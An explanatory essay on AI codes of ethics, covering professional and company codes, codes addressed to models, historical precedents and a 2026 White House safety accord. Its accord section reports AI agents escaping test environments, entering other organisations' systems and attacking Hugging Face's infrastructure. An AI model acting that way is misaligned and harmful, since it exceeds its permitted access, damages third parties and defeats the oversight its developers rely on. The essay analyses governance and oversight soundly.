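# Codes of Ethics for the People and Companies that Build and Run AI: What They Can and Cannot Do

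## What codes of ethics for AI are, and whom they address

A code of ethics is a published statement of how the members of a profession, a company or an industry ought to act. Many go by other names, such as code of conduct, guidelines or principles. Medicine, law and engineering have long had them. Most codes for artificial intelligence (AI) date from after 2015, and their authors include professional societies, groups of researchers, companies, governments and at least one trade union federation. Sampford and Breakey's *Ethics Codes* describes some professional codes as aspirational, listing the values and virtues that a profession prizes, and others as closer to regulation, with detailed guidance on situations at work.

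### What a code adds to law and conscience

The law already forbids much harmful conduct, and most people have a conscience, so one may ask what a code of ethics adds. The philosopher Judith Lichtenberg begins *What Are Codes of Ethics For?* (1996) with that doubt. Obvious provisions are platitudes, and reasonable people will dispute any that are not obvious. Vague provisions need interpretation, and the interpretations will also be either platitudes or open to dispute. Many people also suspect that decent people don't need a code and that unscrupulous people ignore it.

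Lichtenberg replies that few people fit either description. Most would do nothing grossly wrong, but they stray when the temptation is strong, when acting well requires a large sacrifice, when the harm looks slight and when they would suffer little for a breach. A code can give such people a reason to act well that they would otherwise lack.

One way a code of ethics works is by making the people it addresses describe their own conduct. Lichtenberg's example is a professor who regularly makes passes at his students and has never thought of this as a breach of professional duty. A code that names the behaviour in plain words makes it harder for him to avoid seeing it that way. The American Medical Association (AMA) used to condemn "sexual misconduct" without saying what counted, so a doctor could read the rule without applying it to himself. A later version classed any sexual contact during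 the doctor-patient relationship as misconduct.

A code can also reduce the sacrifice that good conduct requires. A professional who alone gives up a profitable kind of advertising loses business to competitors. If the whole profession gives it up, nobody is at a disadvantage, and the combined effect is large enough to seem worthwhile. Lichtenberg assumes that people are more willing to act when the act does more good and requires less sacrifice. Coordination can increase the good and reduce the sacrifice. An AI company deciding whether to delay a product for further tests is in much the same position as the advertiser, which gives companies a reason to make promises jointly.

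A code of ethics can help well-meaning professionals who do not know what to do by passing on what others have learned from similar cases. This is a reason to make codes detailed, since professionals do not need a code for easy cases. A group that publishes a code also publicly acknowledges its obligations, so its members can no longer plead ignorance of them. A law does the same for a whole society, whereas a code commits only the group that adopts it.

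The philosopher John Ladd thought the idea of a code of ethics was confused. He argued that ethics presupposes people who judge for themselves, so rules imposed from outside cannot be ethics. Lichtenberg answers that a code creates only a presumption in favour of compliance. Professionals still have to think about each provision, and those who disagree can refuse openly and give reasons, much as a conscientious objector does with a law. She adds that if Ladd's objection is to the word "ethics", "code of conduct" would serve as well.

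### The main kinds of code

Codes for AI differ in who writes them, whom they address and what happens to someone who breaks them. Membership societies write professional codes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, adopted the current version of its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* in 2018, replacing one from 1992. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adapted that text for "AI professionals" in January 2019. The IEEE, to which many engineers belong, has its own code.

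Researchers have also issued statements independently of any professional society. The best known is the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference in California in January 2017. Companies write principles for themselves. Microsoft drafted its first AI principles in 2016 and formally adopted them in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Their headings include fairness, privacy and security, and transparency. Groups of companies sign joint pledges, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A few codes are tied to laws. Companies can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

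| Kind | Author | Addressee | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional code (ACM, AAAI, IEEE) | A membership society | Members, and often everyone in the field | Penalties up to expulsion from the society |
| Researchers' statement (Asilomar AI Principles) | Participants in a conference | The whole field | Criticism |
| Company principles (Microsoft) | The company | Its own staff and business | Whatever the company decides |
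| Joint industry pledge (Seoul commitments) | Several companies, often with a government | The companies that sign | Damage to reputation |
| Code tied to a law (EU code of practice) | Drafters whom a public authority convenes | Companies that the law covers | Closer attention from the regulator, and penalties if the company has broken the law itself |

The last column varies most. *Codes of Professional Ethics* (Boddington, 2017) distinguishes codes backed by "hard" power from those backed by "soft" power. A licensing board that can end a career has hard power. Soft power includes disapproval from colleagues and pressure from customers, and most AI codes have little else to rely on.

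A code can also be weakened until it requires nothing beyond the law. The AAAI changed little in the ACM's text except the name of the profession, but it altered the opening of the guidance on personal information. The ACM asks professionals to use this information only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights, whereas the AAAI asks them to follow the applicable laws and regulations when using it. An AI researcher in a country with weak privacy law could therefore meet the AAAI's opening requirement while doing things the ACM's rules out. Both societies do go on to ask for specific precautions, including steps to stop others from re-identifying people in anonymised data.

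The number of such documents grew quickly in the late 2010s. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin and colleagues, 2019) surveyed documents that included guidelines from Deutsche Telekom, the report of a German government commission on automated driving, principles from Dubai, an Australian ethics framework and ten principles from the union federation UNI Global. The guidelines listed in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) also include working documents, such as the World Economic Forum's 2019 advice on buying AI systems and 2020 guidance on auditing them from Britain's data protection regulator.

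### Three functions

Codes of ethics are usually classified by purpose, following Mark Frankel (1989), who worked on scientific responsibility at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. An aspirational code declares ideals to strive towards. An educational code helps practitioners understand and interpret their work, and a regulatory code sets rules that a body can use to monitor and discipline its members. *Examining the professional codes of design organisations* explains that Frankel placed these types on a continuum and expected to find all of them in any one code.

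ACM's code shows this. Under Principle 1.1, on contributing to society and human well-being, professionals should use their skills to benefit society and the environment, and give priority to the less advantaged when the interests of groups conflict. The principle is aspirational, since there is no clear point at which a programmer has complied with it.

Principle 2.5, on evaluating computer systems and their risks, is an example of the code's educational function. In it, ACM calls for extraordinary care with machine learning, the technique behind most current AI. If a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, professionals should reassess them often as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. This teaches readers what the general duty to avoid harm involves in a particular kind of work. ACM prints fictional cases with the code for the same purpose. In one, a medical researcher,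 Quinn, has built a tool that links three sets of anonymised or public data, and suggests publishing its source code so that others can check it for errors. In its commentary, ACM points out that outsiders could also use the tool to identify the people in the data.

Principle 4.2 of the ACM code is regulatory. Members should treat violations of the code as inconsistent with ACM membership and consider reporting any they recognise. A report may lead to action against the offender.

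The boundaries are loose, since principle 2.5 could also support a complaint against somebody who deployed a system carelessly. But a clause's function affects how it should be judged. Lichtenberg observes that ideals can be general, while a rule that carries a penalty ought to be specific. The American Institute of Architects separates ideals from rules. It has broad canons, more specific standards to aim at, and mandatory rules, and only breaking a rule is grounds for discipline. ACM and the AAAI mix the two, phrasing nearly every principle and guideline in their codes as something a professional "should" do.

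### Operators, users and models

Codes of ethics for AI address operators, which here means anyone who builds, tests, deploys or runs an AI system. A laboratory that trains a model is an operator, and so are the engineer who tests it and the hospital that uses it to read scans. The word has narrower uses elsewhere. In the EU's AI Act it covers a fixed list of legal roles, including the provider of a system, the deployer, the importer and the distributor. An engineer who works for a provider is not an operator under the Act, though a code of ethics may well address that engineer. In AI companies' policies, an operator is typically a business customer that builds a product on the company's model, rather than the end user who types the questions.

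That last usage appears in a different kind of document, also called a "code of conduct" but addressed to an AI model. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) is an example. The company released a draft on 14 September 2026, opened a six-week public consultation and plans to use the final version to guide the development of its models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the code was a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

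*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code contains red lines that neither users nor operators can override. The models may not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, or evade oversight. They must accept correction and shutdown by authorised people, keep within the task the operator has set, and impose the same limits on any other AI system to which they delegate work.

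Other developers have similar documents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published its Model Spec since 2024. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is written primarily for the company's model, Claude.

People read a code of ethics and decide whether to follow it, whereas a developer uses a code for models during training, hoping the model will come to behave accordingly. Anthropic concedes that this is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes. Expulsion is not a meaningful penalty for a model, so people respond to a breach by correcting the model or shutting it down.

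ACM allows a professional to break an unethical rule, provided they first consider challenging it through existing channels and accept responsibility for breaking it. It also accepts that a professional may have to blow the whistle if managers ignore a dangerous system. Microsoft's draft gives its models no comparable freedom to resist the people in charge of them, because the company wants predictable control and would lose it if a model could override its instructions on grounds of conscience.

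A code for models therefore cannot replace a code for people. People have to write the red lines, test whether the model stays within them and decide whether to release it if it does not, and their duties need to be set out separately. Microsoft has separate texts for this. In addition to its 2018 principles, its staff conduct code refers employees, under the heading *Achieving our mission*, to an internal Responsible AI Standard for developing and deploying AI.

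### A field without a licence

Boddington traces professional codes to an imbalance of power. Professionals have skills and knowledge that clients and the public lack, which leaves those people vulnerable, and a code is meant to limit the misuse of that advantage. This description fits AI developers well. But she argues that a code can work only with adequate backing from institutions and society, and in this respect AI differs from the older professions.

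The legal profession has the firmest system for enforcing its code. In the United States, according to Lichtenberg, the American Bar Association writes model rules, and each state's supreme court adopts a version of them, or the state's own code, as a binding court rule. A grievance committee under the court's authority can then reprimand, suspend or disbar a lawyer. In medicine, enforcement is split between the AMA and state licensing boards. The AMA can at most expel a doctor from its membership. An expelled doctor may go on seeing patients, because only a state licensing board can withdraw the right to practise. The board may use a code of ethics as evidence of the standard the doctor should have met. In both professions the decisive power comes from the state, which controls who may practise.

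AI has professional societies and codes of ethics, but nobody needs a professional licence to train a model. A University of Oxford project on codes of ethics for AI attributed the difficulty to the diversity of the field, which may leave many uses of AI with no corresponding professional body. Many people in AI belong to engineering bodies such as the IEEE, but they don't have to. The project also noted that general statements like the Asilomar Principles may have little effect on those who choose to ignore them.

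ACM's procedures show how far a professional society can go in enforcing its code when it has no licence to revoke. Anyone may file a complaint against a member, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ethics committee can dismiss the complaint or take it further. If the member contests the outcome, the case can reach ACM's governing council, where three-quarters of all council members must vote for a penalty. The listed penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include suspension and bans from ACM's conferences and publications. ACM keeps the proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, so outsiders learn little about how often they take place.

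These penalties are serious for an academic whose career depends on publishing at ACM conferences. They matter much less to a company engineer who does not publish, and they cannot be applied to someone who never joined. Yet ACM addresses its code to anyone who uses computing technology "in an impactful way", a far larger group than its membership. The AAAI likewise offers its code to all AI professionals but can suspend or expel only its own members. For most people who build AI systems, the employer has the real power over their working lives because it can promote or dismiss them. Where the code is a set of company principles, the employer also wrote it.

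## Codes written to prevent a catastrophe

Some codes of ethics for AI are meant to prevent a disaster as well as to encourage good conduct at work. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 call for safeguards in proportion to any catastrophic or existential risk. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In September 2026 six American companies made further promises at the White House, about two months after AI agents belonging to one of them escaped from a test and attacked another firm.

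The authors of such codes seldom explain why a written promise should avert a disaster. The argument needs five premises:

1. The people who make the technology can foresee the danger and control it.
2. They can put what has to be done, or avoided, into rules.
3. Everyone whose conduct matters signs up to the rules.
4. Those who sign keep the rules even when that is costly.
5. The rules take effect before the harm happens.

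If all five premises are true, the disaster does not happen. Most defenders of codes want to show only that a code makes a disaster less likely, which requires the premises to hold only in part. How much a partial failure matters depends on the danger. A chemical plant mostly threatens its own neighbours, so every plant that follows the rules lowers the expected harm. If one careless developer could do irreversible damage across the world, safety depends on the least careful developer, and good conduct by nine out of ten might achieve little.

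### Foresight and control

The philosopher Paula Boddington says that professional codes "rest on the basic idea that professionals have an adequate level of control", and she doubts that AI developers have it (quoted in Davey, 2017, *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington*). Engineers whose building collapses cannot plead ignorance, because their profession expects them to have done the calculations. Doctors know less about the drugs they prescribe, but society accepts that balance of risk. With machine learning, even the developers often cannot explain how a system reaches its output, and systems that keep learning also change after release. A researcher whose system recommends the wrong treatment could honestly say that nobody could have anticipated the mistake.

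In her own writing, Boddington adds that a profession can keep a code only if its field does not advance faster than its members can understand what they are doing.

One case in Davey's article involves a danger that somebody could have found. Courts in several American states relied for years on software from Northpointe that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. The developers had not used race as a factor, but journalists at ProPublica found that the software wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Outsiders with data discovered the fault after the software had influenced sentences, so a code that relied on the makers' own foresight would have missed it.

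Boddington argues that developers who can't guarantee control can at least be open about how much they know, how much they don't and what the risks are. A code can also call for caution when risks are uncertain. ACM, for example, asks professionals either to keep reassessing a system whose risks they can't reliably predict or not to deploy it. That helps only if developers recognise what they don't know, which is hardest with a new kind of failure.

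### Turning a danger into rules

Even developers who understand a danger have to state in advance what people must do about it. Many medical codes grew out of scandals, and Boddington warns that rules drawn from a single disaster can have unintended effects. Doctors prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and thousands of babies were born with malformed limbs as a result. The response made research on pregnant women harder, which left doctors with less evidence about which medicines are safe in pregnancy. It also kept thalidomide from patients with little or no chance of becoming pregnant, although the drug turned out to help treat a complication of leprosy and a blood cancer.

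Rules written for one field can also work poorly in another. Boddington gives the example of social science, where ethics committees borrowed their rules from medical research even though an interview carries quite different risks from a drug trial.

People who write AI codes have no AI catastrophe to learn from, so they extrapolate from smaller incidents or other industries. They must also choose between specific and general rules. An outsider can check whether a company follows a specific rule, such as one that keeps test machines off the internet, but the rule may be useless against the next danger. A general rule covers dangers that nobody has thought of, but lets each company judge its own compliance. The Seoul commitments are closer to general rules, since each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk.

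### The exposed rule-keeper

A code binds only those who adopt it, and they may suffer for following it. Boddington illustrates the problem with a children's book about Jezebel, a girl who never breaks a rule. When a crocodile enters the school playground, Jezebel alone obeys the rule against running, and comes to a bad end. Careful developers who hold back could likewise leave the most powerful systems to people who accept no limits. If they have given up a line of research as too dangerous, they may also know too little about it to protect anyone. Boddington distinguishes sacrificing yourself to a moral ideal from sacrificing other people to it.

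She cites OpenAI's early plan to publish its work openly as an attempt to deal with this problem, on the theory that wide access would weaken malicious developers. OpenAI has since kept its strongest models closed.

The worry that a company will be exposed if it follows rules its rivals ignore is real, but it is also a convenient excuse. Any company can point to a less scrupulous rival, and if they all do, nobody holds back. Joint codes are meant to break that pattern, since restraint puts each company at less of a disadvantage when its competitors share it, as Lichtenberg argued about advertising. The worry is therefore a reason to get more companies to sign. It justifies refusing to sign only when the companies that haven't signed are dangerous and can't be persuaded to join.

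### Costly promises and late rules

A code gives decent people another reason to act well. That may not be enough when a company would lose its lead by stopping, especially since the loss is certain and the danger is not. Political pressure can be even stronger. In 1931 the German interior ministry issued guidelines on medical experiments that required informed consent and banned experiments on the dying. Boddington points out that doctors who knew these guidelines well took part in the atrocities of Nazi medicine only a few years later.

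Signatories can also keep a promise in form while changing the limit it set. Boddington observes that people often reopen limits they had declared permanent, and that a series of small revisions can add up to a change they would never have accepted all at once. She allows that some revisions may be justified, because experience may show that the original fear was mistaken. When a technology is changing quickly, it is hard to tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or betrays the original promise.

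The last difficulty is that many codes are written after a disaster, and most penalties come only after a breach. This is good enough for ordinary misconduct, because the penalty deters the next offender, but it doesn't help if the first serious breach causes the catastrophe. A preventive code has to govern earlier steps, such as starting a training run, connecting a test machine to the internet or releasing a model, and somebody has to check those steps as they happen.

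### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists once wrote rules to prevent a catastrophe before anything had gone wrong. By the early 1970s they could splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried about accidentally creating new diseases. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments, including any that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert genes from cancer-causing viruses. Researchers generally observed the pause.

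In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where AI researchers would gather four decades later. They replaced the pause with a scheme that matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed laboratories, and others were biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scheme into detailed guidelines and made following them a condition of its funding, so a biologist who ignored them could lose a grant.

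The participants at Asilomar were overwhelmingly scientists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. Nobody represented the public, or the technicians and cleaners who would have been exposed first in an accident. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended while their government was building up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that later used the new genetic techniques. The scientists could agree on laboratory safety, but they had no power over a state that wanted dangerous organisms for weapons.

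No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from the late 1970s as evidence grew that the hazards were smaller than feared. It is therefore unclear whether the code prevented a disaster or there was none to prevent. Asilomar does show that researchers will accept a pause before any harm occurs, but the conditions were favourable. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and waiting delayed them by months but did not lose them a market.

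### Responsible Care after Bhopal

The chemical industry stood to lose much more from restraint. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers launched a code called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to improve in areas including pollution, process safety and emergency planning with local communities. For more than a decade after it began, the American programme had no outside inspection and no explicit penalties.

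Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested its effect on pollution in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using records from 1987 to 1996 on thousands of plants. They found no sign that joining had sped up a company's improvement. Measured against the emissions expected for plants of their kind, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions a programme like this attracts companies that want the reputation without the effort.

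Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, published in 2013, found mixed results. Both covered 1988 to 2001 and were designed to account for companies having chosen whether to join. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* estimated that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 per cent, or some three accidents a year for every hundred plants.

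The same code was therefore associated with more pollution and far fewer accidents over the same years. A plausible explanation is that companies had their own reasons to follow the safety provisions. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant and damages the whole industry's reputation, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If so, a voluntary code works best where the signatories would share the damage. This is mildly encouraging for disaster prevention, although nearly all the accidents in the study were much smaller than Bhopal, and a code that reduces frequent accidents may not prevent very rare ones.

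### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators created a stronger system of oversight. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the electricity companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another, and every one of them joined. They did so because they believed that another serious accident at any plant could close them all. The title of the political scientist Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to this belief.

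Every year or two, INPO sends each plant a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies. The team watches the work, interviews plant employees and grades the plant. INPO keeps the reports confidential, but it presents the grades at an annual meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face peers whose own companies might suffer for it. The industry's insurer also takes the grades into account.

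Peer pressure alone was not always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that the company's management was at fault, and the top executives left. In Rees's account, INPO could be persuasive because everyone knew that the regulator backed it.

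Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity that acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel. Inspections by INPO and the regulator had missed it.

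Of the three precedents, INPO comes closest to meeting all five premises. The operators understood their reactors reasonably well and could write procedures for them. All of them joined, and inspectors looked for bad practice before it caused an accident. Unlike AI developers, the companies had little to lose by showing each other how they worked, because most were regional monopolies at the time.

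### The White House accord

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from the company's testing area and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) lists the incident among the events that preceded the accord. In early August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that OpenAI had published details of how the agents coordinated.

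Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack. According to company emails the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing, which then took place without adequate security checks. OpenAI now faces a class action accusing it of breaking California's computer fraud law.

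Other companies had problems similar to OpenAI's. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord, also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about a page long and contains four commitments, none with a date.

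The dates came later. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in October Trump set up a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed a timetable, which the White House published that evening.

| Commitment in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
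| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
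| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs | Companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

A company that ignores all this faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves.

### How far the accord meets the five premises

The promise to monitor alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) assumes that the companies know how to do it. Three of the six had recently lost control of models in their own test environments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said after the signing that ways of addressing the risks "are still under discussion". The companies seem to have had less trouble foreseeing problems than controlling their models. If the *Times* report is accurate, people at OpenAI saw the weakness months ahead, but the company failed to act.

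The accord gives engineers little guidance. It sets the goal of keeping models from hacking but does not specify how to do so. Its wording also closely follows the summer's incidents, which raises Boddington's worry about rules drawn from the latest disaster, though the signatories did include biological and chemical threats among the risks to monitor.

In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm complains that the accord's promise of an outside auditor leaves open who may carry out an audit, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could examine controls it helped to design, or accept a scope that excludes the main risks. Desai's firm sells audits of this kind and would gain from stricter requirements, but anyone can see the gap. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) makes the broader criticism that the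 companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The six signatories include many of the frontier AI developers in the United States, but not Microsoft, Amazon or any developer from another country. How much these absences matter depends on the risk. Each company that secures its own tests removes some of the danger of agents breaking out. But a single capable model without safeguards may be enough to help someone make a biological weapon, and the accord does not cover models from companies that never signed it.

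The hardest test will come when a company has to delay a product because of what its auditor found. The four commitments don't require the auditor's approval before a release, and the companies only partly kept the commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The FTC could in principle pursue a company that falsely told the public it was complying, since deceptive business claims are illegal in the United States. But Duball observes that Trump did not include the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

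The accord does better on timing. The companies have promised controls during training as well as after release, which matters because the Hugging Face attack began in a test. The outside audits may still come too late. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies must hire auditors by the end of the year, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could release several models before an audit is complete and still comply with the accord.

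### The case for the accord

The accord's defenders present it as a partial answer. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters after the meeting that "this is a start." Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that the developers were "moving together as one" and saw no conflict between safety and innovation. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, and accepted that the measures might become law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but grants that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

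The best argument for a voluntary code is speed. It could be ready within weeks and is easier to revise than a statute. Congress was at an impasse, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological change had already made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that existing law would punish companies that neglected security. Safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after the damage is done.

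When an auditor reports a fault to a committee of the board, the directors also cannot claim later that nobody told them. The staff warnings that OpenAI reportedly ignored might have been harder to ignore if they had gone to such a committee. INPO's intervention at Peach Bottom worked in a similar way, by bypassing the managers and going directly to the board.

The accord also seems to lack some of INPO's strengths. INPO applies the same standards to every plant, and the chief executives see one another's grades. It is backed by an insurer that can raise premiums and a regulator that can shut down a reactor. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and sets its own internal standards, so the accord more closely resembles Responsible Care before outside inspection. The companies' regular meetings could produce common standards and shared results. The threat of legislation might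 partly substitute for a regulator, though Trump's opposition to new AI rules weakens that threat.

The companies agreed the timetable on 3 December 2026. As of 6 December, the pledges remained voluntary and none of the deadlines had arrived. The first, for the safety teams, the auditors and the roadmaps, is 31 December. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies to having minimum standards for their controls "in place" by the end of January, but only to "aim" for a board committee meeting by then.

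## Codes written to answer criticism

The White House accord followed a summer of bad publicity and a series of security failures. A company under criticism has reasons to publish a code of ethics even if the code prevents nothing, and critics have suspected technology companies of publishing codes for such reasons since AI codes became common. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) links the rise of these codes to the "techlash", a wave of public anger at large technology companies. In 2018 newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook users, and that Google was helping the US military analyse drone footage. A survey that Green cites covers 36 prominent statements of AI principles, of which two date from 2014 and 16 from 2018.

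The timing of these codes alone proves little about why they were written. Many medical codes also followed scandals, and an organisation that has just learned of a harm has good reason to write rules against it.

### What ethics washing is

An organisation engages in ethics washing when it publishes ethical statements to look responsible or ward off regulation, without changing its conduct or seriously intending to. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. Three other kinds of code can look the same from outside.

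A code can fail even when managers sincerely intend to follow it, because its rules are too vague or because managers set them aside when a rival launches a product. The people harmed are no better off than if the code had been ethics washing. But a sincere company needs better rules and staff with the authority to apply them, rather than the outside pressure that ethics washing calls for.

Other codes are openly meant to win public trust, which is not deceitful in itself. A restaurant that displays its hygiene certificate to attract customers may also have a clean kitchen.

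A code can also delay a law as a side effect, if legislators wait to see whether the voluntary rules work. Companies sometimes prevent a law by improving their conduct. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where environmental groups had more members and stricter rules were therefore more likely. Even if those companies acted only to avoid regulation, they changed their conduct, so this was not ethics washing.

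| Kind of code | What the organisation wants | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics washing | Credit, or freedom from regulation, with business as before | Internal messages that treat the code as publicity; no staff or authority behind it; lobbying against laws that would require the same conduct |
| Sincere code that fails | The conduct the code describes | Money spent on it; products delayed or altered; failures that the organisation reports itself |
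| Code that openly seeks trust | Public confidence | A published aim of winning trust, and facts that outsiders can check |
| Code that delays a law as a side effect | The conduct the code describes | Legislators who give the code as their reason for waiting, without companies having pressed them to |

Lobbying records are especially useful for judging whether a company means what its code says. A company that already intends to take a precaution usually gains from a law that makes its rivals take it too. If it opposes the law, it needs another reason, such as bad drafting or heavy paperwork. People within a large company often have different motives, and the engineers who wrote a code may believe in it while the press office treats it as advertising.

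The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped draft the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, then called the result ethics washing in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He was one of 52 experts the Commission had appointed, and he worked on the "red lines", meaning uses that Europe should never allow. His examples included lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. Members close to industry objected to the phrase "red lines", and the guidelines of April 2019 described such uses only as "critical concerns".

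The deletion supports his charge, because it removed the part that would have constrained companies and governments most. But the guidelines did not prevent regulation. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its legislators drew on the guidelines in writing it. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring but excludes military systems, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons.

### How a code can quiet critics

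In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner argued that ethics had become the easy option for governments that could not or would not regulate technology companies. He thought it was taking over the role of industry self-regulation, and he worried that it would also displace human rights, which states have a legal duty to protect. Wagner proposed six conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously:

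- Outsiders take part early and regularly.
- Somebody independent oversees the commitment.
- The organisation shows how it reaches its decisions.
- It can justify its choice of values.
- Ethics does not replace fundamental rights.
- The organisation explains how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens if they conflict.

Rodrigo Ochigame, a former member of an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, made a stronger accusation in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), an article for The Intercept. A society can leave a disputed technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban it. According to Ochigame, companies can accept the first two, and they funded academic work on ethics partly to keep restrictions and bans out of the debate.

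Ochigame relied largely on emails and experience from one laboratory. These are good evidence that the companies were close to the research, but weaker evidence that lawmakers would otherwise have acted. In May 2019, when many sets of AI principles were appearing, San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition.

Experiments give firmer evidence that voluntary rules reduce the demand for laws. For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz described voluntary environmental programmes to American voters, activists and government officials. Even modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Codes meant to prevent a catastrophe work better if every company joins, but full membership also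 makes the public and officials less likely to demand a law, even if the code is weak.

Green cites an ethnography of ethics work in Silicon Valley, which found that displays of how seriously a company took ethics had become a more important sign of ethical practice than real changes to its products. An outside researcher who had worked on a stalled effort to reduce harassment on Twitter got the impression that the company cared more about deflecting criticism than about solving the problem. Green adds that companies' ethics boards cannot veto projects.

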